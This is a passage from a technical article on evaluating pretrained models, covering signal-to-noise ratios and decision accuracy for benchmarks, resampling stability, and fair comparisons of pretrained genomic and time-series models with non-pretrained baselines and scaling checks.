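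*DataDecide* attributes these differences partly to noise and partly to spread, which it measures as the standard deviation of the recipes' average scores. MMLU ranked recipes well because its scores varied little between seeds, even though the recipes' average scores were close together. ARC Easy was noisier, but the recipes' average scores were widely spread.

### How well the ratio predicts decision accuracy

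Heineman and colleagues tested that explanation with the gap-based ratio. They used *DataDecide* models of 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. They calculated the signal from the 25 small models' final checkpoints. For the noise, they took the standard deviation over each model's last five checkpoints and averaged it over the 25 models.

Across the benchmarks of OLMES, a standard suite for testing language models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at R = 0.791 (R² = 0.626), so a linear fit on the ratio explains a little under two-thirds of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with it. Low noise is not enough if the recipes' scores are also close together. This happens on HellaSwag, where scores hardly change between checkpoints but also differ little between recipes. On ARC Challenge,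 the recipes' scores are widely spread, but the noise is high.

Two benchmarks can have almost the same signal but different noise. With models of 300 million parameters, the signal was 0.056 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and 0.054 on MMLU. The noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of about 6 and 14. Heineman and colleagues recalculated decision accuracy 10,000 times, each time picking one of the last five checkpoints of the small and large models at random. Decision accuracy varied less on MMLU than on CommonsenseQA. A developer using CommonsenseQA could reach a different decision by stopping training slightly earlier.

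We would expect a relationship like this from the misordering formula. Suppose the true averages of 25 recipes are evenly spaced, and each recipe gets one training run with normally distributed noise. If the best and worst recipes are 4 standard deviations apart, the runs will put about 80% of pairs in their true order. This rises to 93% at 12 standard deviations and 97% at 24. Widening the spread helps less and less because the remaining errors are nearly all between neighbouring recipes, where a mistake usually matters little.

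The actual results are less consistent than they would be if noise were the only obstacle, in which case any benchmark with a ratio above 10 would be excellent. The ratios below come from 1-billion-parameter models, and the decision accuracy measures how well 150-million-parameter models predict the order at 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 59.7% |
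| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% |
| DROP | 11.5 | 57.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 55.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 47.7% |

SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, has the highest ratio in the table but one of the lowest decision accuracies. One possible reason is that the 150-million-parameter models are too weak for the task, so their scores are mostly noise even though the larger models' scores are not. Another is that the ranking really changes with size, because the training text that helps a small model most is not the text that helps a larger one most. Reducing the noise would not fix that. A low ratio is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but a high ratio shows only that the benchmark separates models at the size measured.

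Heineman and colleagues compared 22 measures of signal and kept the one whose ratio best predicted decision accuracy, which could also have inflated the result. This probably made little difference, because the relative standard deviation did almost as well as the relative gap, with an R² of 0.566 against 0.569. (The paper doesn't explain why 0.569 is lower than the 0.626 in its main text.) Dividing by the average did help, since the plain gap had an R² of only 0.457. Several measures of how evenly the scores fill the available range predicted almost nothing.

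### Noise and the error of scaling predictions

Some developers want to predict a large model's score rather than rank models. They train models of several sizes on the same text, fit a curve to the scores, and extend it to the size they plan to build. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the actual score.

Heineman and colleagues compared the prediction error with noise alone, because there is only one recipe here and so no spread between models. They predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks and measured noise over the last 30 checkpoints of its training run. Tasks with more noise had larger errors (R = 0.653). The R² of 0.426 is well below the figure for ranking, which makes sense because a curve of the wrong shape can produce large errors even on a benchmark with no noise.

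Noise also limits what we can conclude from an accurate prediction. Suppose the curve predicts 60.0 and the final checkpoint scores 60.2. If the last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point, training that ended a little sooner could easily have produced 59 or 61, so it is luck that the error was only 0.2 points.

### Beyond 1 billion parameters and 25 recipes

The ranking result comes from a small set of benchmarks, mostly English tasks, and a target model size of 1 billion parameters. If the ten OLMES tasks were treated as independent points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.791 would run from about 0.3 to 0.95. Measuring each task at several model sizes adds some information, but less than new tasks would. The wider collection of 30 benchmarks includes several that are closely related, such as five versions of one set of grade-school maths problems.

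Later work often reuses the same models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which looks for ways to rank pretraining text without running benchmarks on the small models, tests its methods on the same 25 recipes. If those recipes are unusual, results from several papers could share the same bias. *DataDecide* warns that the recipes may not represent future ones and that it tried only one ratio of text to parameters.

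Decision accuracy also depends on how the small models were trained. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports more than 20,000 training runs and finds that small models can give poor rankings of recipes when trained with an ordinary learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation between small-model and large-model rankings rose above 0.92 for all three architectures tested, and rankings improved on nearly every measure. If decision accuracy on a benchmark is only 60%, the cause may therefore be how the small models were trained rather than the benchmark itself.

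Developers have to assume that the ratio still works for larger models, because nobody has trained 25 models of 13 billion parameters to check. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for models up to 32 billion parameters by taking the noise from one family's checkpoints and the signal from at least eight publicly available models with similar training compute. HellaSwag's ratio fell from 40 at 1.5 billion parameters to 8 at 32 billion. Nearly all of the fall came from the signal, which dropped from 0.180 to 0.028 as the scores of strong models bunched together near the top. The ratio for a set of 500 competition maths problems rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion, as the models became able to solve some of them. Because the ratio can change this much with model size, it should always be reported with the size of the models used to calculate it.

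The publicly available models compared in these ratios differ in architecture and training method as well as data, so their scores are likely to be further apart than those of two recipes that one developer is choosing between. A benchmark may therefore separate rival companies' models clearly and still be too noisy to help a developer choose a data filter.

*Olmo 3* used this ratio to decide how to evaluate its models. Its developers measured noise across the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, and signal across ten outside models with about the same training compute. As a result, they switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full test sets where these existed. They also removed CruxEval, which asks models to predict what a piece of code will do, from the average score used in the later part of training, but still reported it separately because it tests something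 the other benchmarks don't. A low ratio is a reason to leave a benchmark out of an average, where its noise would hide differences on the other benchmarks, but it doesn't make the ability it tests less important.

### Resampling the questions instead of retraining

Checking a benchmark by drawing new samples of its questions is far cheaper than retraining, since it needs only a record of which questions each model got right. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, use this approach for their *stability score*. They draw a random sample of the questions, rank the models on it, and repeat this K = 100 times. The score is the average Kendall's τ between all pairs of the resulting rankings:

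stability = ( 2 / (K(K − 1)) ) Σ τ(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

They applied it to 15 benchmarks in maths, reasoning and knowledge, using models from four families. The full benchmarks had an average stability of 0.59, which means that two samples of questions put about 80% of model pairs in the same order. A selection of about 35% of the questions reached 0.69.

Part of that improvement follows from the selection method, which favours questions that separate models widely and questions that larger models get right when smaller models of the same family do. Removing the questions on which a small model beats a large one is bound to make the rankings steadier, whether or not those questions were bad.

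*Benchmark²* also has a *discriminability score*, which is closer to a measure of signal and doesn't account for noise. It multiplies the relative standard deviation of the models' scores by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than 2 points apart. AIME 2024, a maths competition, gets one of the highest scores, 0.74, but it has only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so any two models that don't tie count as meaningfully different.

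Resampling measures only sampling error, because the models stay the same. Heineman and colleagues give BoolQ as an example of a benchmark with little sampling error but a lot of noise between checkpoints. The Olmo 3 team dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between answering "yes" and "no", which can produce this kind of noise. If 60% of 3,000 questions have the answer "yes", a checkpoint that always answers "yes" scores 60%, and a later one that always answers "no" scores 40%. Resampling gives each score a standard error of 0.9 points, so if the two were rival models, nearly every resample would rank them in the same order, even though a few more training steps could reverse it.

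The general reason is that training noise can affect many answers at once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that random choices made while a model writes its answers act on each question separately, but a training seed does not. If the answers to N questions each have variance v from run to run, and the average correlation between them is c, the variance of the overall score is

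Var = (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)c)

With 3,000 questions, each answered correctly in 60% of runs, v is 0.24. If c is zero, the standard deviation of the score is 0.9 points. If c is just 0.01, it is 5 points, and adding more questions can't bring it below 4.9. This may explain why Heineman and colleagues found the most noise between checkpoints in AutoBencher, even though it was the largest benchmark they tested, with more than 30,000 questions written by a language model. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy had less noise.

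However, Wang mainly criticises measures based on seeds and checkpoints, because they always use the same questions. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, A could easily score higher than B on another 100 questions. This could happen even if B scored higher than A on the original questions throughout training.

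Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, using a significance test based on the individual questions. If question sampling accounted for all the differences, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag, so seed noise was larger than question sampling would suggest on Natural Questions and smaller on HellaSwag.

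For two finished models, resampling the questions is enough to estimate the noise, because the models won't be retrained. An evaluator who wants to claim that one training recipe would beat another on new questions needs both the standard error from sampling questions and the error from retraining. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This slightly overstates the total, because the standard error from sampling questions already includes some of the random variation in individual answers.

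## Comparing pretrained models with models that had no pretraining

Models' scores on a benchmark can differ widely, with very little noise, for reasons other than pretraining, such as size, architecture, or how well the models learn from the benchmark's own training examples. To measure what pretraining contributes, an evaluator needs the score of a *non-pretrained baseline*, a model trained only on the downstream dataset or not trained at all. The *pretraining benefit* is the pretrained model's score minus the baseline's, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

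### What each baseline tests

| Baseline | What it can use | If the pretrained model only ties | If the pretrained model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, or always the most frequent answer | Nothing about the example | The model can't do the task in this set-up, or the labels are mostly noise | The set-up probably has a fault, or there are too few test examples |
| A model that sees only part of the input | For example, a question without its passage | The task doesn't require the hidden part | The full input confuses the model, or its training went badly |
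| A linear model on simple features | Crude properties, such as letter counts | A crude pattern may explain the model's whole score | The model's outputs obscure information that was plain in the input |
| A small network trained from scratch | The dataset's own training examples | Those examples are enough to match what the pretrained model can do | The small network's design suits the task better, or the comparison was unfair |
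| The randomly initialised counterpart | The same examples, with the pretrained model's architecture | The pretrained weights added nothing here | Pretraining left the weights in a worse state than random ones |

When the answer is a number, a baseline can predict the average instead of the most frequent answer. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tried this on experiments in which biologists switch a gene on or off in cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes. For a gene missing from the training data, the baseline predicts the average outcome over the genes in that data. This prediction is the same whichever missing gene the biologists changed, yet none of the deep-learning models consistently beat it. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed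 best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep-learning methods.

In a related test on pairs of genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most of the measured genes, three of the pretrained models predicted the same activity whichever pair the biologists had changed.

Hiding part of the input is most useful for tests of language, such as a reading test that a model might pass without seeing the passage. The evaluator can run this check on the pretrained model itself, since the aim is to find out what the hidden part adds.

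A pretrained model may tie with simple features on a valid benchmark if summarizing its output discards useful information. *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* (Tang, Somia and colleagues, 2025) used ten datasets for predicting whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Except on the protein CTCF, a small network given only the frequency of each two-letter combination did about as well as one given a summary vector from Nucleotide Transformer, a large pretrained model. A convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the sequence, did much better with the model's full output. The summary vector had lost information useful for the task, so the tie was no reason to reject the datasets.

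In their screening of DNA datasets, Tang, Qi and colleagues require pretrained models to beat a linear classifier. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a dataset can meet it even if a small network trained from scratch would beat every pretrained model.

Evaluators can also strengthen the from-scratch baseline. In *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining*, Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully (2025) first trained a DNA model to predict missing letters in the task's own sequences, without using the labels, and then trained it on the labels. It matched or beat a model trained from scratch with the same compute. If a model pretrained on whole genomes only ties with this baseline, the benefit of pretraining probably comes from learning to predict missing letters, with little added by the extra genomic data.

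The randomly initialised counterpart isolates the effect of the pretrained weights better than the other four baselines, because only the starting weights differ. But a model can beat it and still be poor, since a large network may learn so badly from random weights that it scores lower than a small network even after pretraining adds 20 points.

### One set of data, two opposite verdicts

In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) fine-tuned three architectures, each with and without pretraining, on the 28 datasets of the GUE benchmark. One, DNABERT-2, is a 117-million-parameter transformer, a design that can relate any part of a sequence to any other. The other two, ConvNova and U-Net, are convolutional networks. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) times 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

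Ten of the datasets concern yeast histone marks, which are chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around. DNABERT-2 averaged 56.0 on these datasets with pretraining and 42.3 without it. ConvNova averaged 55.0 either way, within a point of the pretrained DNABERT-2. An evaluator would therefore conclude that pretraining helps a lot on these datasets if they tested DNABERT-2, but not at all if they tested ConvNova.

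The next table gives DNABERT-2's pretraining benefit on each group of datasets, calculated from the published averages. The last column uses whichever of the two convolutional networks did better without pretraining.

| Datasets | Benefit over its random counterpart | Benefit over the better convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Protein binding, human (5) | +37.2 | +22.9 |
| Splice sites (1) | +29.5 | −1.5 |
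| Promoters (6) | +23.1 | −3.8 |
| Protein binding, mouse (5) | +18.2 | +2.1 |
| Histone marks, yeast (10) | +13.7 | +1.0 |
| Virus variants (1) | +3.1 | +3.1 |

Splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin RNA, have the second-largest benefit from pretraining by one measure and a negative benefit by the other. Only the human protein-binding datasets have a large benefit by both measures, so they are the best candidates for comparing pretrained models.

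Karpinsky and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds, so small differences in the table mean little. On four of the ten histone datasets, ConvNova's scores with and without pretraining are identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for separately trained models and may be a copying error. On the other six, the two averages differ by only 0.1 points, although ConvNova scored 8.3 points higher without pretraining on one of them and 7.5 points lower on another. It is reasonably safe to say that ConvNova gained almost nothing from pretraining on average, but these runs are too unreliable to show its effect on any single histone dataset.

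### Seven genomic models with random weights

Part of the contrast between DNABERT-2 and ConvNova may come from their *tokenisers*, which split DNA into the units that a model processes. ConvNova reads single letters, while DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which joins letters that often occur together into longer pieces. Other models use *k-mers*, which are pieces of a fixed length, such as six letters.

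Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization to Transfer*, compared seven genomic models with their randomly initialised counterparts on 52 tasks. The random models were surprisingly strong, and those that read single letters often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read longer pieces of sequence. Pretraining seemed to help mainly the models that read longer pieces, and they conclude that it brings "modest, tokenizer-gated improvements".

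An earlier version, titled *Genomic Foundationless Models*, had a harsher conclusion. It reported that randomly initialized models could match or surpass pretrained ones, and that most of the pretrained models provided "minimal utility". People still cite the paper under the old title, so it is worth checking which version a citation relies on.

Paper Notes' *Tokenization to Transfer*, an online summary of the study, lists the gains from pretraining on a set of histone tasks. On the 100-point scale, they range from 1.4 points for Caduceus, which reads single letters, to 17.7 for a version of Nucleotide Transformer that uses k-mers. The randomly initialised Caduceus already scored about 62, so pretraining had less room to improve it. The tokeniser doesn't explain every result. Mistral, a 580-million-parameter model, also reads single letters but gained 14.8 points, so size or architecture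 must matter as well.

To isolate the tokeniser's effect, the team pretrained two copies of HyenaDNA that differed only in their tokeniser. The copy with six-letter tokens averaged 32.6 on the downstream tasks, and the single-letter copy averaged 13.9. Karpinsky and colleagues found the opposite for convolutional networks, where switching from single letters to BPE reduced ConvNova's average over all 28 datasets from 61.1 to 49.7. The tokeniser clearly affects scores, but which one is better depends on the network. To show that the tokeniser also controls how much pretraining adds, each version would need to be compared with a randomly initialised counterpart.

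### Making the comparison fair

DNABERT-2's random counterpart may have done badly simply because Karpinsky and colleagues fine-tuned it with a protocol that DNABERT-2's developers had designed for pretrained weights. A network that starts from random weights often needs a higher learning rate and more training. Vishniakov's team tried six learning rates and used the best, according to Paper Notes, and pretraining improved DNABERT-2 by only 5.9 points on their histone tasks. Those tasks came from a different benchmark, so tuning may not account for the whole gap between 5.9 and 13.7 points.

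Paper Notes reports that full fine-tuning consistently outperformed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less resource-intensive method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA particularly disadvantages a randomly initialized model because most of its weights stay random, so it exaggerates the benefit of pretraining.

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compares pretrained models with well-tuned supervised models in genomics, satellite imaging and time series, and finds that the pretrained models did not yet outperform the supervised ones in any of the three. In satellite imaging, ordinary convolutional networks with small changes matched the best pretrained models. In forecasting, a classical method that predicts each value from earlier ones, when given a long history and run on modern hardware, beat every open pretrained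 model.

The opposite mistake is to tune only the baseline. If an evaluator tries 50 configurations of a small network but only one of the pretrained model, the small network has 50 chances to score well by luck. Both models should have the same tuning budget, and the evaluator should choose their settings on validation data that is not used for the final score.

Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) provide a good example of a fair test in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*. They trained networks to identify cell types in microscope images, using the same data splits and optimiser for pretrained and random weights, and trained the random networks for longer. Pretraining still raised macro-F1, which gives every cell type equal weight, by 4.3 points for a convolutional network and 3.4 for a transformer. The transformer averaged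 88.2 with pretraining and 84.8 without, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4 over three seeds. The standard error of its gain is √(0.6²/3 + 0.4²/3), or about 0.42 points, so the gain is about eight times its standard error. A small pretrained network also beat a much larger one trained from scratch, so comparing the two without noting which was pretrained would have been misleading about their architectures.

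Evaluators also have to decide whether to freeze the weights. Comparing a frozen pretrained model with a frozen, randomly initialized one tests the features that pretraining produced. Fine-tuning both models tests pretraining as a starting point for further learning. Evaluators often compare a frozen pretrained model with a small network whose weights all adapt to the task, but the result then reflects both the effect of pretraining and the effect of freezing the weights.

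*Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 57 datasets to compare five frozen DNA models with a convolutional network trained from scratch. Four of the five did better than the network at classifying regions of the human genome, but all five did worse on most tasks from other species. Feng and colleagues point out that the network could adapt all its weights to each dataset, but this was also true for the human datasets, so it can't fully explain the difference.

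Results also depend on how evaluators extract features from a frozen model. Feng and colleagues got much better results by averaging the model's output over the whole sequence than by using a single summary vector. On one bacterial dataset, averaging raised HyenaDNA's AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, from 0.689 to 0.864. An evaluator who used only the summary vector could easily have concluded that HyenaDNA had learned almost nothing relevant.

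### Paired tests across many datasets

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, asked how much pretraining helps models classify recordings with several channels, such as brain signals and movement data. They took seven released models from four families and made five randomly initialised versions of each. They froze all the weights and trained two linear and two nonlinear classifiers on the models' outputs. They averaged over seeds and classifiers to get one pretrained score and one random score for each model on each dataset. Six of the models had 26 usable datasets and the seventh had 27, giving 183 pairs of scores.

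Pretraining improved results in 127 of the 183 comparisons, made no difference in 3 and worsened them in 53. The mean gain was 2.58 points. Every model did better on average with its pretrained weights, with gains from 1.43 to 5.19 points.

The researchers ran a *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* for each model to see whether gains like these could be luck. The test takes the difference between the two scores on every dataset and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign. It then adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. If pretraining made no difference, the two sums should be similar. Because each comparison stays within one dataset, it doesn't matter that some datasets are much harder than others.

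Running seven tests gives seven chances of a false positive, so Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six, and so on. Three models had p-values below 0.05 before the correction, but only NuTime did afterwards. MOMENT-Small's p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.066 (0.011 × 6).

MOMENT-Small had 21 wins, one tie and four losses. A *sign test*, which only counts wins and losses, gives p = 0.0009, which would easily remain significant after the correction. The Wilcoxon test gives weaker evidence because it also takes the size of the differences into account, and two of the four losses were around 20 points, among the largest differences of all. So there is strong evidence that pretraining helps this model on most datasets of this kind, but much weaker evidence that the gains outweigh the losses. An evaluator should decide which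 of these matters before looking at the scores.

A single test on all 183 pairs gives p < 0.001, but the pairs aren't independent because the same datasets recur for each model. The researchers are right to rely on the separate tests instead. Pretraining may still help the six models with non-significant results, since a test on 26 very different datasets could easily miss a gain of two points.

Two of the datasets show why an evaluator should examine each case where pretraining lowered a score. On AtrialFibrillation, MOMENT-Small scored 11.7% with pretraining and 31.0% with random weights. The dataset has 15 test examples and three classes, so guessing would score 33%. Neither version could do the task, so the 19-point drop is not evidence about the effect of pretraining. On HandMovementDirection, a four-way task with brain recordings, MOMENT-Small scored 27.0% with pretraining and 48.8%,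 far above chance, without it. NuTime improved with pretraining on the same dataset, from 25.1% to 32.1%. As with the histone data, the result of screening this dataset with a single model would depend on which model was used.

The gain from pretraining also depended on the classifier. MOMENT-Large gained 2.59 points with linear classifiers and 0.93 with nonlinear ones, while Mantis gained 1.15 with linear classifiers and 3.97 with nonlinear ones.

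Three methods designed for time series, all without pretraining, scored higher on average than every pretrained model. ROCKET, which passes the data through random convolutional filters and trains a classifier on the results, averaged 75.4% on the 24 datasets that all the methods completed. Mantis, the best pretrained model, averaged 73.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to Mantis because its score is an average over four classifiers. Still, it suggests that scores being near their ceiling doesn't fully explain why the gains from pretraining were small.

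### Is the dataset or the pretraining at fault?

If a baseline without pretraining beats a pretrained model in a fair comparison, the dataset may be too easy or biased in a way that lets simple methods succeed. Alternatively, the pretraining may have taught the model nothing useful for the task. A benchmark should exclude datasets that are too easy but keep those that give low scores to models because their pretraining was poor. Excluding every dataset where the baseline wins would remove the evidence of bad pretraining.

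Some baseline wins seem to come from the data. Tang, Somia and colleagues split their datasets at random and warn that related DNA sequences may be in both the training and test sets. A network trained directly on the DNA letters could exploit those similarities. For gene perturbation, *Systema* reports that simple averages performed about as well as established deep-learning methods on ten datasets. If switching off almost any gene changes cells in much the same way, an average will predict most of the change. The scoring can also favour an average. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) describes measures that reward a model for always predicting the average, and others that penalise it. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* judges that "the jury is still out", noting that newer benchmarks have found measures on which pretrained models do better.

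There is also good evidence that the pretraining itself is sometimes the problem. For one task, Tang and Somia trained the same small convolutional network on different inputs to predict how strongly short stretches of human DNA activate a gene. The network did worse with the outputs of most of the frozen language models than with the raw DNA letters. But it did better with the outputs of Sei, a network trained on 21,907 sets of labelled measurements of how cells package and use DNA, than with those of any language model. Evidently, some kind of prior training can improve results on this dataset.

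The researchers then used these small networks to predict the effect of changing single letters of DNA. In one cell type, the predictions had a correlation with laboratory measurements of 0.32 when the network was given raw DNA letters, 0.19 when it was given Nucleotide Transformer's outputs and 0.58 when it was given Sei's. Sei was trained on a similar task, and some of its training data may overlap with the test data, so its lead may be inflated. Sei did worse than most of the language models at predicting how cells splice RNA, which suggests that its advantage depends on how closely its training matches the task. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of frozen genomic models, similarly attributes one large model's poor results to its pretraining on microbial DNA, whereas nearly all the tasks concern animals, plants and other complex organisms.

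Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a similar result for gene perturbation. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell measurements added little, but a simple linear model with features from other perturbation experiments consistently beat everything else they tried on the single-gene datasets. Prior knowledge of the right kind can therefore improve scores on these datasets too.

### Why DNA may teach a model so little

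Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, offer an explanation for weak genomic pretraining. They trained five transformers on English text, five on DNA tokenized with BPE and five on DNA split into six-letter pieces. All 15 had the same architecture, 90 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 5 billion tokens of training data.

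They measured how far each model's predictions for a hidden token were from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 4,096, this distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

D = log₂ 4096 − H = 12 − H

where H is the entropy of the prediction in bits. The average D was more than 10 bits for text, about 3 for DNA with BPE, and less than 1 for DNA with six-letter pieces. H was therefore under 2 bits for text, which is like choosing between fewer than four equally likely tokens. For BPE it was about 9 bits, or 512 tokens, and for six-letter pieces more than 11 bits, or over 2,000 tokens. After all that training, the six-letter models were still close to guessing.

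The DNA models also agreed less with one another about which tokens are similar. For each token, the researchers listed its ten nearest neighbours in each of two models, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.54 for text and about 0.40 for DNA, or roughly seven and six shared neighbours out of ten. The models in each group had seen the same data in the same order.

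The researchers then estimated *Fisher information*, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. It was concentrated in the layers that relate tokens to each other in the text models, but mostly in the embedding layers, which represent each token separately, in the DNA models. This suggests that the DNA models relied on which tokens were present and made little use of their arrangement. That would fit with Tang and Somia's finding that a summary vector from Nucleotide Transformer was little more useful than counts of two-letter combinations.

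However, Rochkoulets and colleagues tested no downstream tasks. A model could fail to predict most of a genome, because most of it is close to random, and still learn the few patterns that matter for finding genes. The fine-tuning results give some support for this. According to Paper Notes, pretraining raised the scores of the two models with k-mer tokenisers on histone tasks by 11.1 and 17.7 points, although k-mer predictions were the closest to uniform. High entropy may explain why genomic pretraining is inefficient, but it doesn't show that the resulting weights are useless.

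### Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

Reducing the labelled data is probably the easiest experiment to run. A small network with no pretraining may outperform a pretrained model only because the dataset has enough examples to teach it the whole task. If so, the pretrained model should do better than the small network when there are fewer examples. If pretraining taught the model nothing relevant, it should do no better against the small network with 500 examples than with 50,000.

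*Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* reports a clear advantage for a pretrained model, Nucleotide Transformer, in recognising places where two genes have joined abnormally. A classifier using Nucleotide Transformer's outputs needed about 2,600 examples to reach 95% of its best performance, while an earlier specialised network needed more than 14,000 to reach 95% of its own best. The classifier's best accuracy was 96.7%, so with about 2,600 examples it had already reached about 92%, above the specialised network's best of 89.4%. The two networks have different architectures, so crediting the whole advantage to the pretrained weights would require testing a randomly initialised Nucleotide Transformer as well.

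In other studies, reducing the labelled data has helped pretrained models less. Tang and Somia included a task with only 10,774 sequences to test a case with little data, and three of the four language models still gave worse results than the raw letters. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, two of the three genomic models overtook the supervised baselines when data was scarce, and the model that was worst of the three with full data became the best. Changing the amount of labelled data can therefore reorder the pretrained models as well as change their lead over the baseline. Results also vary more between seeds when training sets are small, so this experiment needs more repeats than the original comparison.

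A harder split tests whether the baseline relies on similarities between training and test examples. For DNA, the evaluator can keep related sequences on the same side of the split. Graemer and Di Caprio similarly kept all the cells from one microscope image together. If the baseline's score drops sharply under the harder split while the pretrained model's holds up, pretraining has a benefit that the original split didn't show.

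If the pretrained model and the model without pretraining both lose most of their accuracy, the train-test split was not what limited the pretrained model. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reports that predictors built on pretrained models lost most of their accuracy on gene perturbations whose effects were unlike any in the training data, and so did the simple baselines. The pretrained models may have learned nothing in pretraining that carries over to unfamiliar genes, or the inputs may not contain enough information for any model to succeed.

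Testing a second family of models guards against mistaking one model's weakness for a property of the dataset. The families should differ in architecture and tokeniser, and each needs its own randomly initialised counterpart. If one pretrained model clearly beats both its counterpart and a well-tuned small network, the dataset can reveal a benefit from pretraining, even if the other models do not show one. If they all fail, the dataset is more suspect, but the models may share a fault. Most genomic models learn by predicting missing or upcoming DNA, so testing five of them may amount to a single test of that method. A model trained differently, such as Sei, is then more informative than a sixth model of the same kind.

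## Checking whether scores rise with data, size and training time

Evaluators also check the scaling trend, which is whether more pretraining raises the score, because a pretrained model can beat every baseline and still gain nothing from further pretraining. A model with ten times as much pretraining as another is probably better, and a benchmark that doesn't separate those two is unlikely to separate two models that are nearly equal. Pretraining can be increased with more data, a larger model or longer training, and a benchmark's scores can rise with one of these but not another.

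### Three tests and what to hold fixed

| What increases | What to hold fixed | Usual statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, with a new model for each amount | Number of parameters, kind of data, quality of tuning | Slope and R² of the score against the logarithm of the amount of data |
| Parameters, or total compute | Kind of data, tokens per parameter, quality of tuning | Whether scores put the models in exact order of compute, or the rank correlation between size and score |
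| Training time within one run | Questions, prompt and scoring | Rank correlation between training step and score |

For the data test, the evaluator fits a straight line to the scores:

score = a + b log₁₀(D)

D is the amount of pretraining data, so b is the points gained for each tenfold increase. In the earlier DNA example, scores of 68, 70 and 71.5 with a tenth, a third and all of the data give a slope of 3.5 points and an R² above 0.99. The flat scores of 71.6, 71.2 and 71.5 give a slope of −0.1 and an R² of 0.07.

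R² measures how closely the scores fit a line, not how large the rise is, so a benchmark that gained exactly 0.1 points per tenfold increase in D would have an R² of 1. R² is also unreliable with only three points, since three random scores give an R² of at least 0.5 half the time. Tang, Qi and colleagues use an R² cut-off of 0.4 in their DNA screening. Comparing the slope with its standard error is more informative. The standard error is the seed variation divided by √Σ(x − x̄)², where x is log₁₀(D). With a seed variation of 0.6 points, it is 0.6/√0.5, or 0.85 points, so a slope of 3.5 is a clear rise.

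A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the full run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on a tenth of the data, though using it would save compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model, and the checkpoint is saved before that happens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used language models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the pretraining loss of a model with 268 million. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error of the prediction by 98%. Also, if data is scarce, a long run may repeat the same data, so training time increases but the amount of distinct data does not.

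Tuning matters most for the smallest models. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include a good setting 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. If an evaluator tries four settings at every size, the small models will be tuned less well than the large ones, and the trend will look steeper than it is.

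The size test also needs a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, because a large model trained on little text can lose to a small one trained on a lot. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fixed it at 20 tokens per parameter. Accuracy on 12 benchmarks then followed

−log Q = A / C^α

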